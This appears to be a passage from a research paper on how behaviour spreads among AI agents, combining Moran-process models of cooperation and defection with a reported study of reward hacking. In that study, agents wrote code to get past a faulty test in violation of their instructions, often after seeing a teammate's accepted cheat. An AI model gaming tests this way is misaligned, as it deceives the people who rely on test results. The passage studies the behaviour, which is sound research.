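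Agents can also pick up behaviour by reading each other's work, without any user or provider replacing them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one incorrect test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to get around a test. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

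Success explains only part of this imitation. In one experiment, 96% of agents cheated when the record labelled a cheat as accepted. When the record included an extra line about an audit reversing the decision and penalising the teammate, 68% still cheated. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated too, compared with 7% of agents working alone. In the Moran process, by contrast, a strategy that earns less than the alternative is less likely to spread. Vaid suggests that agents may treat the record as permission to cheat and may also learn a working method from it, which they can use even if someone else was caught.

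The effect depended heavily on the model. Without a cheat in the record, 9% of GPT-4.1 agents and 17% of GPT-5.6 Terra agents cheated. One accepted cheat raised these shares to 86% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted cheater raised the share of cheaters to 11% in the next round and 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, the share stayed at 12%. But in smaller teams, most agents ignored a warning if the cheat had already been accepted in the record.

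The habit lasted mainly within a conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting new conversations might therefore undo much of this imitation.

These results show that behaviour can spread through a population within a few rounds while every model's weights stay the same, so a selection model that counts only replacements would leave out this kind of spread. They do not show that defection would spread in the same way in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because cheating on a test doesn't reduce another agent's payoff.

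### Updating many agents at once

The Moran process replaces one agent at a time, but an update can change every copy of a model at once. Suppose all 100 agents in a population play TFT, and an update switches the 60 that run the same model to ALLD. The other assumptions of the ratio formula are unchanged, with β = 0.1, long-run average payoffs and no further newcomers. Selection still favours TFT, because the 40 remaining TFT players average 1.79 and the ALLD players average 1.

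For each update size, the table compares one update with the same number of ALLD newcomers arriving one at a time. Each newcomer dies out or takes over before the next arrives.

| Number of agents that switch to ALLD | ALLD takes over if they switch together | ALLD takes over if they switch separately |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002% | 0.0002% |
| 20 | 0.04% | 0.004% |
| 40 | 0.8% | 0.008% |
| 60 | 7.7% | 0.01% |
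| 80 | 38% | 0.015% |

An update that switches 60 agents to ALLD at once is nearly 700 times as likely to end in permanent defection as 60 separate switches. A single ALLD player has to spread against selection at every mix from one defector to 99, which gives the exponent of 9.8 in the ratio formula. The update skips the first 59 mixes, where TFT has its largest advantage. Those mixes account for 8.2 of the 9.8.

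Arriving together helps TFT much less. Ten TFT players that enter an ALLD population together have a 34% chance of taking over, compared with a combined chance of 30% for ten that enter separately. A lone TFT player loses nothing to defectors in the long run, so it benefits less from having other TFT players around.

Updates have an even greater effect if providers do all the copying. Suppose five providers run 20 agents each and always change all 20 at once. They copy each other as agents do in the Moran process, and the average payoff of a provider's agents determines its fitness. There are then only four possible mixes of TFT and ALLD providers, compared with 99 mixes of individual agents. TFT's payoff advantages at these four mixes are 0.38, 0.79, 1.19 and 1.60, which add up to 3.96. Multiplying this sum by β gives an exponent of about 0.4, so TFT is only 1.5 times as likely to replace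 ALLD as ALLD is to replace TFT. The ratio was 18,000 when agents changed one at a time.

If one of the five providers switches to ALLD, the other four eventually follow with probability 16%, close to the 20% for a change that doesn't affect payoffs. Providers may respond to payoffs more strongly than single users do, because they can average over many customers, but β would have to be about 25 times as high to restore the original ratio. If they respond less strongly than that, the strategies they happen to release would matter far more than in Chen and Fu's model.
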